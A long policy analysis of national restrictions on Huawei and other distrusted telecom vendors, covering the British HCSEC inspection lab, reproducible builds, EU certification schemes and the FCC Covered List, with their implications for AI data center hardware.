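Australia, Sweden, Canada and Germany did not cite any of these incidents as reasons for their restrictions. Secret evidence may have played a part, however. Flournoy told Bloomberg that the 2012 breach had helped shape Australia's position on Huawei, and Rogers said that evidence of tampered updates was among the causes of national bans. Australia acted first, in August 2018. It told carriers that the risk came from vendors "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". The announcement did not name Huawei, but the company disclosed that it had been excluded. The government also had a technical reason. In 5G networks, sensitive functions move out of the central core toward the antennas, so carriers could no longer contain a distrusted vendor by keeping it out of the core. The Sydney Morning Herald later reported an intelligence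 assessment that using Huawei equipment safely would require measures against more than 300 separate risks.

Malcolm Turnbull, then Australia's prime minister, described the ban in his memoir as a precaution, writing that Australia had found a loaded gun, not a smoking one. Huawei has cited him as saying that Australia had no evidence against it. Turnbull rejected this and told Bloomberg that he had deliberately avoided commenting on whether such evidence existed.

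Sweden's telecom regulator attached its ban to the licenses for a 5G spectrum auction in October 2020, after consulting the armed forces and the security service. The security service described China as one of the biggest threats to Sweden and pointed to the party-state's influence over private companies. Canada waited until May 2022 to announce its ban, eight months after China freed two Canadians it had detained after the arrest of Huawei's finance chief in Vancouver. Like Australia, Canada warned that foreign governments could compel the vendors to act against its laws or interests. In July 2024, Germany used contracts with its three main carriers instead of a formal ban, and its interior minister cited espionage, sabotage and excessive dependence.

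| Country | What the restriction covers | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5G equipment from the vendors described | Immediate for 5G; none for older networks | Carriers built their 5G networks with other vendors |
| Sweden | Huawei and ZTE products in central functions of the auctioned 5G bands | January 1, 2025 | Courts rejected Huawei's challenges in 2021 and 2022; the deadline has passed |
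| Canada | Huawei and ZTE equipment in 5G and 4G networks | June 28, 2024 for 5G; December 31, 2027 for 4G | The bill meant to make the policy binding lapsed in January 2025; the government introduced a successor that June |
| Germany | Huawei and ZTE parts in 5G cores, then their management software in the access and transport networks | End of 2026 for cores; end of 2029 for the software | The first deadline falls this month; antennas may stay |

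The long deadlines suggest that these governments did not believe an attack was already under way. Germany, for example, is leaving software it considers a risk in place for more than five years. Fear of Chinese retaliation and the cost of faster removal explain part of the delay, but a government that knew of an active backdoor would probably have moved sooner.

### Classified proof or no proof

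Proof might exist and remain secret for good reasons. Bloomberg reported that investigators reconstructed the Australian attack from informants and intercepted conversations, and publishing that material could have exposed the informants. Victims also have reasons to stay silent. The African Union kept quiet for a year after finding the data transfers, and few carriers want to tell customers that somebody copied their calls. Australia also accepted a costly quarrel with its largest trading partner, which is easier to understand if its agencies had seen something alarming.

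The United States has spent more than a decade trying to persuade other governments, and a convincing technical report would have helped. US agencies have published detailed evidence about other Chinese hacking operations without giving up every source. They also had unusually good access to Huawei. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, describe a program called Shotgiant, in which the NSA broke into Huawei's corporate network to look for links with the Chinese military, and read employees' email, including the founder's. Huawei says nobody has produced evidence of wrongdoing from this operation. The lack of published evidence doesn't prove Huawei innocent, since the NSA would be reluctant to reveal what it had read.

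The allies' reactions are more informative, because some allies saw classified material. Britain received the American details on lawful-intercept access in late 2019, yet in January 2020 it allowed Huawei a limited role in 5G. It reversed that decision in July. Germany also received the details and took more than four years to agree on a partial removal. Either the intelligence showed only that Huawei could gain access, which is all O'Brien claimed in public, or these governments thought they could manage the risk.

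The secret evidence most likely contains one or more real intrusions through Huawei's updates or staff, but no permanent backdoor in all its products. Flournoy's statement and the number of officials briefed make it hard to dismiss the Australian incident as an invention. Every customer and laboratory that examined the equipment could have found a universal backdoor, but none has published one. If this is right, the public record points to updates and maintenance access, which a buyer can't judge by inspecting the hardware on delivery. It offers little support for the popular image of a spy chip hidden on a circuit board.

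## Inspecting a distrusted vendor's products

A laboratory with a vendor's source code and several years to study it should learn much more than a buyer who checks a device on delivery. Huawei had become a large supplier to British carriers after BT chose it for a major network upgrade in the mid-2000s. The British government wanted to manage the risk without giving up the equipment, so it arranged for a laboratory to examine it. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, and its overseers published unusually frank reports on what it could and couldn't establish.

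### Huawei's money, GCHQ's instructions

Huawei owned the centre, fully funded it and employed its staff, who numbered about 40 by the end of 2018. On security matters, they followed requirements set by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and later by its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, which shares its initials with the US counterintelligence center). The staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The managing director had spent 40 years at GCHQ before joining Huawei, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*.

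Parliament's intelligence committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre with Huawei's money. When it learned otherwise, it objected to a "self-policing arrangement" and asked for GCHQ to employ the staff (UK Government reply, 2013). The government kept the staff at Huawei. Its review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (UK Government, 2013), explains that Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated outsiders' access to the code. GCHQ instead took the lead in senior appointments, and an Oversight Board began work in 2014. GCHQ's head of cyber security chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as his deputy, and the other members came from Huawei, government departments and the carriers.

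The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere, and found small lapses but no major concerns. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* mentions three reports on low-impact flaws that reached Huawei before the NCSC or the carriers. In 2020 Huawei delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late, though the board judged that this had not delayed the work.

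The inspectors tested products individually and in copies of the carriers' networks. They completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and 42 in 2019, enough to examine every relevant product about once every two years. They normally sent their findings to the NCSC, the affected carriers and Huawei's engineers at the same time. In 2019 they delayed giving Huawei the full details of one flaw because it was serious enough to matter nationally. Such a delay would be even more useful today, since China's 2021 disclosure rule would probably require Huawei to report the details to the industry ministry.

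### Matching source code to a running device

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler and other tools then turn it into a binary, the machine instructions that the device runs, in a process called a build. Binaries are very hard to read, so inspectors prefer to study the source. But carriers install the binary, and a vendor could show inspectors clean source code while shipping a binary built from different code.

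Inspectors can close this gap by repeating the build:

1. The vendor hands over the complete source code, with the tools and settings it used.
2. The inspectors build the product themselves.
3. They compare their binary with the one the vendor released, and account for harmless differences such as embedded dates.
4. They check that the carriers' equipment is running the released binary.

Matching a vendor's binary to its source code works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always produce the same binary, apart from differences that engineers can explain. If builds from the same source vary in ways engineers cannot explain, inspectors cannot tell whether a difference comes from hidden code. The NCSC called a successful match "binary equivalence".

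Even a perfect match doesn't show that the source code is safe or well written, or that the tools used to compile it can be trusted. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that an altered compiler can add a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source. Inspectors who used such a compiler from the vendor would reproduce the backdoor and still get a match.

HCSEC first tried to match source code to a Huawei product in 2011. It failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the parts of the code that covered features British carriers had bought. Huawei did not supply the full code until 2017, so for most of the centre's first seven years its staff were reading incomplete code that they could not tie to the equipment in use. The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2015 report had found the risks sufficiently mitigated, but its *Annual Report 2018* gave only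 "limited assurance".

The builds didn't match even with the full code available. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* explains why. Huawei's engineers built products on virtual machines that still contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of their compilers were long out of support and could produce different output from the same input, or optimized the code differently depending on the machine's settings. Components with identical version numbers had different contents. Huawei and the centre got one of four pilot products, a piece of broadband equipment, to build repeatably, but no British carrier could install that version because it depended on other software the carriers didn't have.

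These problems look more like disorganization than concealment. A vendor would probably not need to disrupt its whole production to hide one altered binary, although that disruption would have made the alteration very hard to find.

Huawei then simplified the process for particular products. By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, and eight passed in 2020. Huawei promised matching builds for every carrier product it sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC doubted this would last, because the matching builds still came from a special project for one country rather than from Huawei's normal way of making software.

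### Seventy copies of OpenSSL

This centre reported the several hundred flaws and issues that British officials found in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the increase to better inspection tools and a few very poorly written components, not to worsening products. Many of the flaws were serious and basic, such as default passwords and memory errors in parts of the software that strangers could reach.

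For example, the centre found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a free software library that encrypts connections, in the software of one 4G base station. These came from four different versions, and there were also 304 partial copies. When somebody discovers a flaw in such a library, the vendor has to find and repair every copy. A later release had only six complete copies, from two versions, but the Oversight Board reported that it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

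The same product broke Huawei's own rules for safe programming, which require functions that check whether data will fit into the memory set aside for it. In places, Huawei's programmers had redefined safe functions to call the unsafe versions, so the code looked compliant. The NCSC suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering. The board called this a proposed budget for "as yet unspecified activities", and a year later the NCSC had still seen no credible plan. The NCSC had also found that Huawei, while repairing critical flaws in broadband equipment, added a command that switched off protective checks.

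Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported in 2020. By the end of that year, Huawei and the carriers had updated or replaced about half of the many circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system. But the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* found no overall improvement toward the quality that the NCSC expected.

The Strategist's *Huawei lessons from the United Kingdom*, a commentary from an Australian security think tank, observed that the overseers became less confident as the centre learned more. It argued that this was a reason to keep Huawei out of Australia's 5G network. The NCSC at first concluded that the discoveries showed the inspection was working. Both conclusions are reasonable, since knowing about the flaws helped the carriers defend their networks, but they also knew that more would come.

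### Bad code and hostile intent

The NCSC said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went much further, presenting the 2019 report as confirmation that the company's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). The report could not have confirmed this, because inspectors at the time could not show that the code they had read was the code in British networks, or reliably tell a planted flaw from an ordinary mistake.

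The flaws don't prove that Huawei was unusually careless. John Gilmore, an American programmer and digital rights campaigner, complained on a cryptography mailing list that the team was finding "plenty of typical industry-wide security issues" (Gilmore 2020, *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*). Britain published no comparable study of Ericsson or Nokia, so it is hard to say how far he was right. The NCSC did find that Huawei fell short of ordinary good practice, and had been asking it for proper control of source code and builds since 2010.

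The NCSC warned that an attacker with enough access could use the flaws, whatever their cause, to read users' traffic or shut down parts of a network. It knew of no case in Britain where anyone had exploited the worst flaws found in 2019.

### Five versions of one base station

An inspection result applies only to the version the inspectors examined. In 2019, four British carriers used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them. Huawei said they all came from one global product line, but its patches replaced so much code that the centre had to analyze each carrier's software separately. The NCSC also had no evidence that the British versions matched those used abroad, so it couldn't rely on other countries' tests.

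Hardware revisions made the problem worse. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List of foreign organizations to which American exports need a license. Huawei began replacing American components, and late that year the centre started examining the modified products. It concluded that it would need to analyze far more hardware to have the same confidence in them, which might limit how many products it could cover. Inspectors cannot repeat a chip's build. To compare a chip with its design, engineers have to photograph it layer by layer, which destroys the sample and cannot establish with certainty that other chips match the design.

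The inspection centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, so the export restrictions that came with the listing also applied to it, and it had trouble obtaining test tools. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the list.

### Britain's change of mind in 2020

In January 2020, the British government still thought it could manage the risk of using Huawei's equipment. It kept the company out of the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and capped its share of the rest at 35 percent. One of the conditions was that the centre inspecting Huawei's products continue its work.

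In May the United States tightened its export controls. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, explains that the sanctions essentially stopped any company that used American intellectual property or manufacturing equipment from supplying Huawei. Reports soon followed that TSMC would stop making Huawei's chips. On July 14 the British government announced that carriers could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and would have to remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020) also places the American sanctions between the two British decisions.

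The NCSC said the US rule had led it to change its strategy for Huawei. Inspectors had spent a decade learning about products built around familiar chips, and Huawei would now have to redesign those products with replacement chips that would be very hard to assure. The trade press article *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense* reports that the agency expected Huawei's supply to suffer within three to twelve months. Huawei offered to reserve enough existing stock to meet two carriers' needs for five years, which would have eased a shortage but would not have increased confidence in its later products.

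The technical argument was sound and also politically convenient. The United States had been pressing for a ban, and 38 Conservative members of Parliament had rebelled against the government over Huawei in March. The ban did not follow from the discovery of a backdoor, and the Oversight Board had no part in the decision.

Removal is slow because carriers have to replace equipment while keeping their networks running. In *2020 Statement on Huawei* (Dowden, 2020), the responsible minister warned Parliament that a shorter timetable would increase the risk of disruption to mobile service. The government put the total cost of its 2020 decisions at up to £2 billion and the delay to 5G at two to three years.

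Parliament passed a law in 2021 that allowed ministers to enforce the ban, and in October 2022 the government sent binding orders to 35 companies. They had until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei equipment from the core of their networks, a deadline that BT missed. They have until December 31, 2027 to remove it from the rest of their 5G networks. The orders don't require complete removal from older mobile networks or fixed broadband, so some Huawei equipment can stay in service and will still need to be inspected.

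### Certification by the industry and the EU

Few countries could staff a laboratory like the one in Banbury for one vendor, let alone for every vendor. Certification spreads the cost across buyers, because an accredited laboratory tests a product against a published standard and every buyer can use the result.

The mobile industry's version is the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), which the carriers' association GSMA runs with the standards body 3GPP. Auditors first examine how the vendor develops and maintains its products. A laboratory then tests a particular product for required security functions, looks for open network ports and known vulnerabilities, and feeds it malformed data to see whether it fails. These tests should catch default passwords and some of the cruder errors found in Banbury, but they are much less likely to find a backdoor activated by a secret command.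 Huawei and ZTE have taken products through the scheme, as have Ericsson and Nokia, so it doesn't separate the vendors that governments distrust from those they prefer.

The EU's scheme, the EUCC, covers a wider range of hardware and software, including chips, network equipment and, in principle, a server's management controller. It applies the Common Criteria, an international standard under which the vendor states what its product protects and against which threats, and a laboratory tests those claims. The EU adopted the scheme in January 2024, and it has applied since February 2025. It has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which differ mainly in how skilled an attacker the product must withstand. At the high level, the laboratory also examines source code or hardware designs for the security functions. Certification is voluntary unless another law or a customer requires it.

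An EUCC certificate gives a buyer more assurance than the vendor's own claims, but it covers only a specific version of a product. The scheme's patch procedures help with routine updates, but they can't guarantee that the vendor will refuse a later government order to sign a malicious one. Neither the EUCC nor NESAS assesses which government could give that order.

On January 20, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed revising the EU Cybersecurity Act, the 2019 law that created the framework for certificates such as the EUCC. Under the revision, the Commission could designate a foreign country as a cybersecurity concern after a risk assessment. It could then list suppliers controlled from that country as high-risk and keep their components out of important systems, even if the components had passed every test. Mobile carriers would have 36 months from the publication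 of such a list to remove the suppliers' key components. The proposal names no country or company. It covers 18 critical sectors, including cloud services and data centers, so the rules could eventually affect AI servers.

The plan is still a proposal and needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Until they agree, each state decides which vendors to exclude.

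The Commission mainly argues that product tests can't measure a foreign government's influence over a supplier. It also wants to replace a voluntary approach that left large gaps. The EU had recommended restrictions on high-risk 5G suppliers in 2020, but by June 2023 only ten of the 27 member states had imposed any. A carrier in one country can therefore depend on equipment that a neighboring country considers too dangerous.

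Huawei objects that excluding suppliers by country of origin, without evidence or technical standards, violates EU principles of fairness and proportionality as well as world trade rules. China calls the plan protectionist. Carriers worry about the cost of replacing equipment that works. Some of these objections are self-interested, but a list based on nationality could exclude harmless parts along with dangerous ones and shelter European manufacturers from competition.

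Huawei's demand for technical evidence is harder to accept after Banbury, where security-cleared staff with access to the source code still took about seven years to obtain all of it. The member states object instead that the EU treaties leave national security to them, and a government that has chosen to keep Chinese equipment may not want Brussels to overrule it.

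## The FCC's Covered List and the removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment

In March 2020 the United States adopted the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which treats equipment from certain vendors as too risky to keep, whatever an inspection might find. The country never set up a laboratory like the one in Banbury. The Act required the FCC to publish the Covered List, which names communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. It also required the agency to pay smaller carriers to remove their Huawei and ZTE equipment, a program soon known as rip and replace.

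### Five billion dollars for small carriers

Many rural carriers had bought Huawei and ZTE equipment because it was cheap, and they were required to remove it even though it still worked. Congress first appropriated $1.9 billion to replace it, but the carriers requested about $5.6 billion. The FCC checked the claims, accepted just under $5 billion of them, and told carriers in 2022 that it could pay about 40% of the accepted amount.

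The missing $3.08 billion was more than half of the program's cost. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow it from the Treasury and repay it with what companies paid for radio frequencies in a spectrum auction. Broadband Breakfast, a trade publication, reported in September 2026 that the auction had repaid the loan.

Disposal was a difficulty as well as money. Carriers must destroy the old equipment and keep proof that they did, so that it can't be reused in another network, and one carrier could not prove that it had destroyed its equipment.

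None of this money went to AI data centers, but the program shows what a late ban costs. Removing a distrusted vendor's equipment would be easier in a frontier AI cluster than in a rural phone network in one respect, because the cluster's operator replaces most of the servers within several years anyway, as newer chips make them uneconomic. A ban on new purchases would therefore gradually remove the vendor's servers without a special fund. Power and cooling equipment stays in the building much longer, so the same ban would remove it more slowly.

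### Chinese carriers that kept their racks

Taking away a company's license doesn't remove its hardware either. In August 2026 the bipartisan House Select Committee on the CCP published *Stranger Pings* (2026), an investigation of China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, three state-owned carriers that sell connections rather than equipment. The FCC had already denied or revoked their licenses to operate as telecom carriers in the United States, but all three had kept equipment, space in data centers and network connections, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). According to the committee, the FCC can limit what such companies sell but can't remove their equipment or end their relationships with other networks.

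The companies did not cooperate voluntarily, so the committee subpoenaed them and interviewed their staff. It concluded that the American subsidiaries were not truly independent of their parents in mainland China and Hong Kong.

The committee found that one of the networks appeared in routes to servers used by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telecom companies. It also found unusual routing that coincided with Chinese state-sponsored attacks, according to *US Panel Warns of Chinese Telecom Cyber Risks* (2026), a news agency report. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times replied that the claims had no factual basis and reflected a misunderstanding of how global communications work (Chen, *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*, 2026).

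They have a point about the routes, because internet traffic crosses whichever networks connect the two ends, and a carrier can be on the path to a hacker's server without knowing it. But this doesn't address the finding about the remaining equipment, which a data center's owner could confirm by inspecting the racks. The committee wants Congress to widen federal authority over such companies and pay for removing their infrastructure, much as it paid for removing Huawei's.

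### From a security finding to a sales ban

The Covered List works through an old rule about radio interference. Nearly every electronic device emits some radio energy, even without an antenna, so a new model generally needs FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell it in the United States. Phones and other transmitters go through certification, in which a private body approved by the FCC reviews the test results. Makers of servers and network switches can usually choose a lighter procedure, the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, in which they declare that the product complies and normally file nothing with the FCC.

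A listing then takes effect in several steps, which Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026), in *Tip of the Spear*, a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, describe as an emerging playbook:

1. A national security body determines that a product poses an unacceptable risk. This can be a security agency, the Commerce Department or a committee of several agencies, and Congress can also make the determination by law. The FCC can't add anything on its own initiative.
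2. The FCC puts the product on the list, usually on the next business day. It does not examine the threat again.
3. New models can no longer get authorization, which keeps them off the market.
4. Models with an existing authorization stay legal to import, sell and use, unless the FCC makes a further order against them.
5. Exemptions may follow, either for a type of product or for particular models.

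Goel and colleagues point out that this procedure is fast and hard to challenge. A bureau of the FCC updates the list, and the agency has argued that a company must appeal to the full commission before a court can hear the case.

The FCC's listing of Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, three Chinese makers of cameras and radios, applies only to certain uses, such as guarding critical infrastructure. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure because it included anything "connected to" an important sector. In July 2026 the FCC adopted a narrower definition, limited to systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the country. Information technology is still among the relevant sectors, so the listing could well apply to security cameras at a large AI data center.

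### Named companies, then parts, then places

The first Covered List, published in March 2021, named companies. At first, a listing mainly meant that carriers couldn't spend federal subsidies on those companies' equipment. Congress then told the FCC to stop authorizing the equipment, and the FCC adopted rules to do so in 2022. Since late 2025, the FCC has extended the restrictions in two ways.

| In effect from | What can't get new authorization | What decides |
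|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Telecom and surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, for some of them only for certain uses | Who made the product |
| December 2025 (adopted in October) | Devices containing a radio module that is itself on the list | Who made a part |
| December 2025 | Foreign-made drones and their critical components | Where the product was made |
| March 2026 | Foreign-made consumer routers | Where the product was made |
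| July 2026 | Foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots | Where the product was made |
| October 2026 (adopted in July) | Devices containing digital hardware from companies named on the list | Who made a part |

The drone entry was the first to cover equipment by where it is made, regardless of who makes it. On paper, it applies to a German factory as much as to one in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, another law firm's alert, says the new entries are widely understood to be aimed at China.

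The categories are narrower than they sound. "Routers" means devices for home use that customers can install themselves. The inverter entry covers equipment that converts direct current to alternating current, operates in parallel with the public grid and can be monitored or controlled remotely. The robot entry covers only mobile, network-connected robots heavier than 4.4 pounds, so fixed factory robots are exempt. The FCC (2026) updated the list again on September 9, and in late October these were still the only product categories on it.

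The evidence behind the entries is mixed. The router determination cites Volt Typhoon, Flax Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, hacking campaigns that exploited vulnerable network equipment. But most of the routers hijacked in Volt Typhoon were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates, a problem that domestic manufacturing would not have solved. The determinations also cite dependence on foreign supply chains, which may be a good reason to want domestic factories but isn't evidence of tampering.

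### The Buy American test

To decide whether a product is foreign for these entries, the government adopted a test from federal purchasing rules. A "domestic end product" must be manufactured in the United States, and domestic components must make up more than 65 percent of the cost of all its components. The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029. American design doesn't count, so a router designed in California and assembled in Vietnam is foreign.

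Suppose a drone assembled in Texas has $100 worth of components. If $60 worth are American and $40 worth are Japanese, it fails the cost test. If $80 worth are American and the other $20 buys a Chinese flight controller, it passes, although the controller is the part a saboteur would want most. A separate rule might still exclude the drone if the controller's maker is named on the list. The cost test measures the domestic share of a product's value, which is a poor guide to who can control the product. This would matter even more for an AI server, because its management controller is a tiny fraction of the price.

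The purchasing rules also generally waive the cost test for commercial off-the-shelf products made in the United States. If the same waiver applies here, a company could assemble such a product in Texas almost entirely from Chinese parts and still call it domestic.

### Conditional approvals

A maker whose product fails the test can ask the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval, which takes particular models off the list for a limited time. According to Morrison Foerster, the applicant must name every owner of at least 5 percent and give the nationality of its directors. It must list the components with their countries of origin and identify who is responsible for software updates. It must also submit a dated plan for manufacturing in the United States, with the planned investment and quarterly progress reports.

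By late April 2026, Netgear, Adtran, Amazon and its subsidiary eero had won approval for routers. Most companies that have won approval are from the United States or allied countries.

The questions about ownership and updates bear directly on tampering, but the manufacturing plan does not. A promise to build a factory in three years doesn't make this year's router safer, so its inclusion in the application suggests that the government is using a security power partly to bring manufacturing back to the United States. Goel and colleagues call the FCC the "tip of the spear" of this policy. A company with trustworthy firmware that doesn't want to build an American factory may have a harder time than a company with less trustworthy firmware that does.

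### Older models and their updates

Until 2026, a listed company could keep selling any model that the FCC had authorized before the ban. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington research institute that favors a hard line on China, complained in April that this let the threat "quietly proliferate across the American market". The FCC (2025) had already created a procedure for stopping such sales, and on June 26, 2026, it applied the procedure to equipment added to the list in 2024 or earlier. Nobody may now import or market those models, which include older products from Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision.

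FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) describes this as revoking the authorizations, which is slightly too strong because owners can keep using the equipment they have. The June order also left out newer entries, such as foreign routers and products from the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel. In July the FCC proposed a similar ban on importing and marketing certain drones, which the law firm Pillsbury describes as "military-grade".

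Listed devices that remain in use still need updates, but under FCC rules even a firmware update can count as a modification, and nobody may modify a listed device. Applied strictly, the router entry would have stopped security patches for foreign-made routers already in American homes, leaving them open to the kind of attack the entry was meant to prevent. The FCC therefore waived the rule for routers and drones until January 2029. It has also allowed some hardware changes to routers for a year because the original parts were in short supply.

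In comments to the FCC in September 2026, FDD proposed that listed companies seek a new authorization for minor security updates so that officials could screen the patches. A malicious update is a serious danger, as the Australian allegation against Huawei illustrates. But the FCC has no laboratory that could analyze a patch quickly, and attackers can keep using the flaw until the patch is released.

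### Any part that runs above 9,000 pulses a second

A ban on Huawei's products has little effect if Huawei can still sell its chips to other brands. The FCC closed this gap in July 2026 with a rule on "logic-bearing hardware components". It covers any part that works digitally with timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses per second, or that uses radio-frequency energy to process data. This threshold, 9 kilohertz, is the lowest frequency the FCC regulates and has no particular connection with security. The rule covers practically all ordinary modern processors, since they run at millions or billions of pulses per second.

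The definition excludes chassis, cables, simple resistors, plain battery cells and bare motors. It probably covers battery management systems and motor controllers. The FCC also names baseboard management controllers as parts that need logic to function.

The rule bans a device containing a listed company's part only if the FCC would refuse to authorize the device had that company made all of it. For example, if the FCC would refuse to authorize a Huawei version of a product, it now refuses any brand's version that contains a Huawei chip. The rule took effect on October 13, 2026, and doesn't apply to models already authorized or to applications pending on that date. It covers parts only from companies that are themselves on the list, so a part isn't covered merely because its maker produces drones or routers abroad.

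The FCC argues that a compromised chip, like a compromised management controller, is hard for security software to detect. It adds that the chip may lie dormant for years and can be almost impossible to repair. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, objected that many digital parts have nothing to do with users' traffic. The FCC replied that such a part could still cause power surges or help attackers erase a device. It cited AcidRain, a program that wiped satellite modems in Europe in 2022, as a precedent for erasing devices. AcidRain was a poor example because nobody had tampered with a chip. The attackers got in through the operator's management network and sent the modems a destructive program.

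Chris McGuire made the better argument for the rule, that a sub-supplier can compromise a chip without help from the company that assembles the device. But the rule offers limited protection against this, because most sub-suppliers are not on the Covered List.

### A trusted switch with one HiSilicon chip

An American brand that sells network switches for data centers might plan a new model with one inexpensive chip from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary, and everything else from companies in the United States, Taiwan and Japan.

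Huawei's subsidiaries count as part of Huawei, so the chip comes from a listed company. It is digital and fast enough to be logic-bearing. If Huawei had built the whole switch, the FCC would almost certainly refuse to authorize it, because the listing covers Huawei's telecommunications equipment. For these reasons, the new model can't get authorization, and the brand can't import or sell it in the United States. The chip's price, its function in the switch and whether a laboratory has found anything wrong with it don't matter.

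Small changes to the example lead to a different result:

- If the FCC's rules had already allowed the same switch onto the market in 2025, with the same chip, the brand could go on selling it.
- If the engineers replace the chip with one from a Chinese company that isn't on the list, the new model is legal.
- If they choose an American chip but run firmware on it that Huawei wrote, the component rule doesn't apply, because it covers only hardware. The FCC found too little support for including software and foresaw trouble enforcing such a rule, although it had earlier listed equipment with built-in antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

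The first enforcement came on October 22, 2026, against less important products. Smalley (2026) reported in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* that the FCC blocked a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera that contained HiSilicon chips. The agency noted that HiSilicon markets its chips for surveillance and advertises built-in face detection. Many camera chips have that function, and it isn't evidence of a backdoor, but the FCC didn't need such evidence to block the products.

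Brands may struggle to apply the rule. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Covered List Roundup* points out that there is no central list of all the companies whose parts trigger the ban. A manufacturer has to work out which of its suppliers are subsidiaries or affiliates of a listed company, and it may buy through distributors who don't know either. The FCC is no better placed to apply the rule to a switch that a company can approve by its own declaration, because the agency normally receives no parts list for it.

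### The list inside an AI data center

David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute told the FCC that hidden components pose especially serious risks in data centers. They suggested banning digital parts from any company under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, a rule that would probably have covered a Taiwanese company's factory in mainland China. The FCC declined, citing thin evidence in the record and the enormous practical difficulties that manufacturers had described.

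The rule that remains excludes very little of what a frontier cluster contains. It bars new switches from Huawei and ZTE, and other brands' new switches with Huawei chips. An AI server with a Huawei chip might also be illegal, depending on whether the FCC counts it as telecommunications equipment, but the question may rarely arise. Aspeed, which supplies the management chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin design, isn't on the list, and a hardware rule wouldn't cover the chip's firmware anyway.

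Where a server is assembled doesn't affect its authorization, because servers are not among the foreign-made categories on the Covered List. A contract manufacturer can ship one from Shenzhen on the same terms as one from Texas, as long as no listed company produced it or contributed a forbidden part. Bare circuit boards from China are probably legal too, because they generate no timing signals until someone solders chips onto them, so they resemble wiring more than logic hardware.

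Optical transceivers contain digital chips, but the FCC observed that none of the leading makers it had identified, including the Chinese company InnoLight, was on the Covered List. It cited this as a reason to expect low costs. The component rule therefore hardly affects Chinese optics in AI clusters. According to Goel and colleagues, Reuters has reported that a separate entry for transceivers is under active consideration.

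The inverter entry could apply to solar panels or battery storage beside a data center. It doesn't apply to the power shelves inside the racks, because they convert alternating current to direct current, the opposite of what an inverter does. A data center that already has listed equipment can keep it.

### The bill for wider rules

CCIA (2026), a trade group for computer and communications companies, estimates that the FCC's 2026 actions on the Covered List could cost businesses $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the agency adopts the rules it has since proposed. CCIA prefers measures against foreign adversaries to restrictions on everything made abroad.

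The FCC itself estimates a much lower cost for the July order, at most $300 million at first and $40 million a year after that. About $287 million of the initial cost is for online marketplaces, which the order requires to display authorization numbers. The estimate includes very little for redesigning products because the FCC believes few manufacturers still buy chips from listed companies.

The two estimates measure different things. CCIA's includes the bans on whole categories, which affect many more companies than a ban on Huawei's chips. Its members would also bear many of the costs, so they benefit from a high estimate. The FCC's estimate of the benefits is weaker than either. The FCC states that the benefits could exceed $1 billion a year, and supports this by calculating that preventing one percent of malicious cyber activity would save hundreds of millions of dollars. But it doesn't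 estimate how much of that activity the order would prevent.

FDD thinks the current rules are too narrow. It argues that thousands of authorized devices with parts from listed companies remain installed across the country, and that the FCC can't judge a device's risk without knowing who made its parts. It wants the agency to ban every component from a listed company, including software, in stages to spread the cost. It also wants authorizations to expire. They now last indefinitely unless withdrawn or canceled, according to *FCC Expands Covered List Prohibitions to Devices with Certain Logic-Bearing Hardware Components* (2026), another Wiley Rein alert.

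Banning every component would add little security in the case of parts such as screws, and the FCC has asked whether it has the legal power to go that far. FDD has a stronger case for requesting parts lists. Under a proposal the FCC put out for comment in July, applicants would disclose who made each hardware and software component, and where. The agency expects this to cost up to $10,000 per hardware product and less than $5,000 per existing software program, and thinks about half of all products already meet the requirement.

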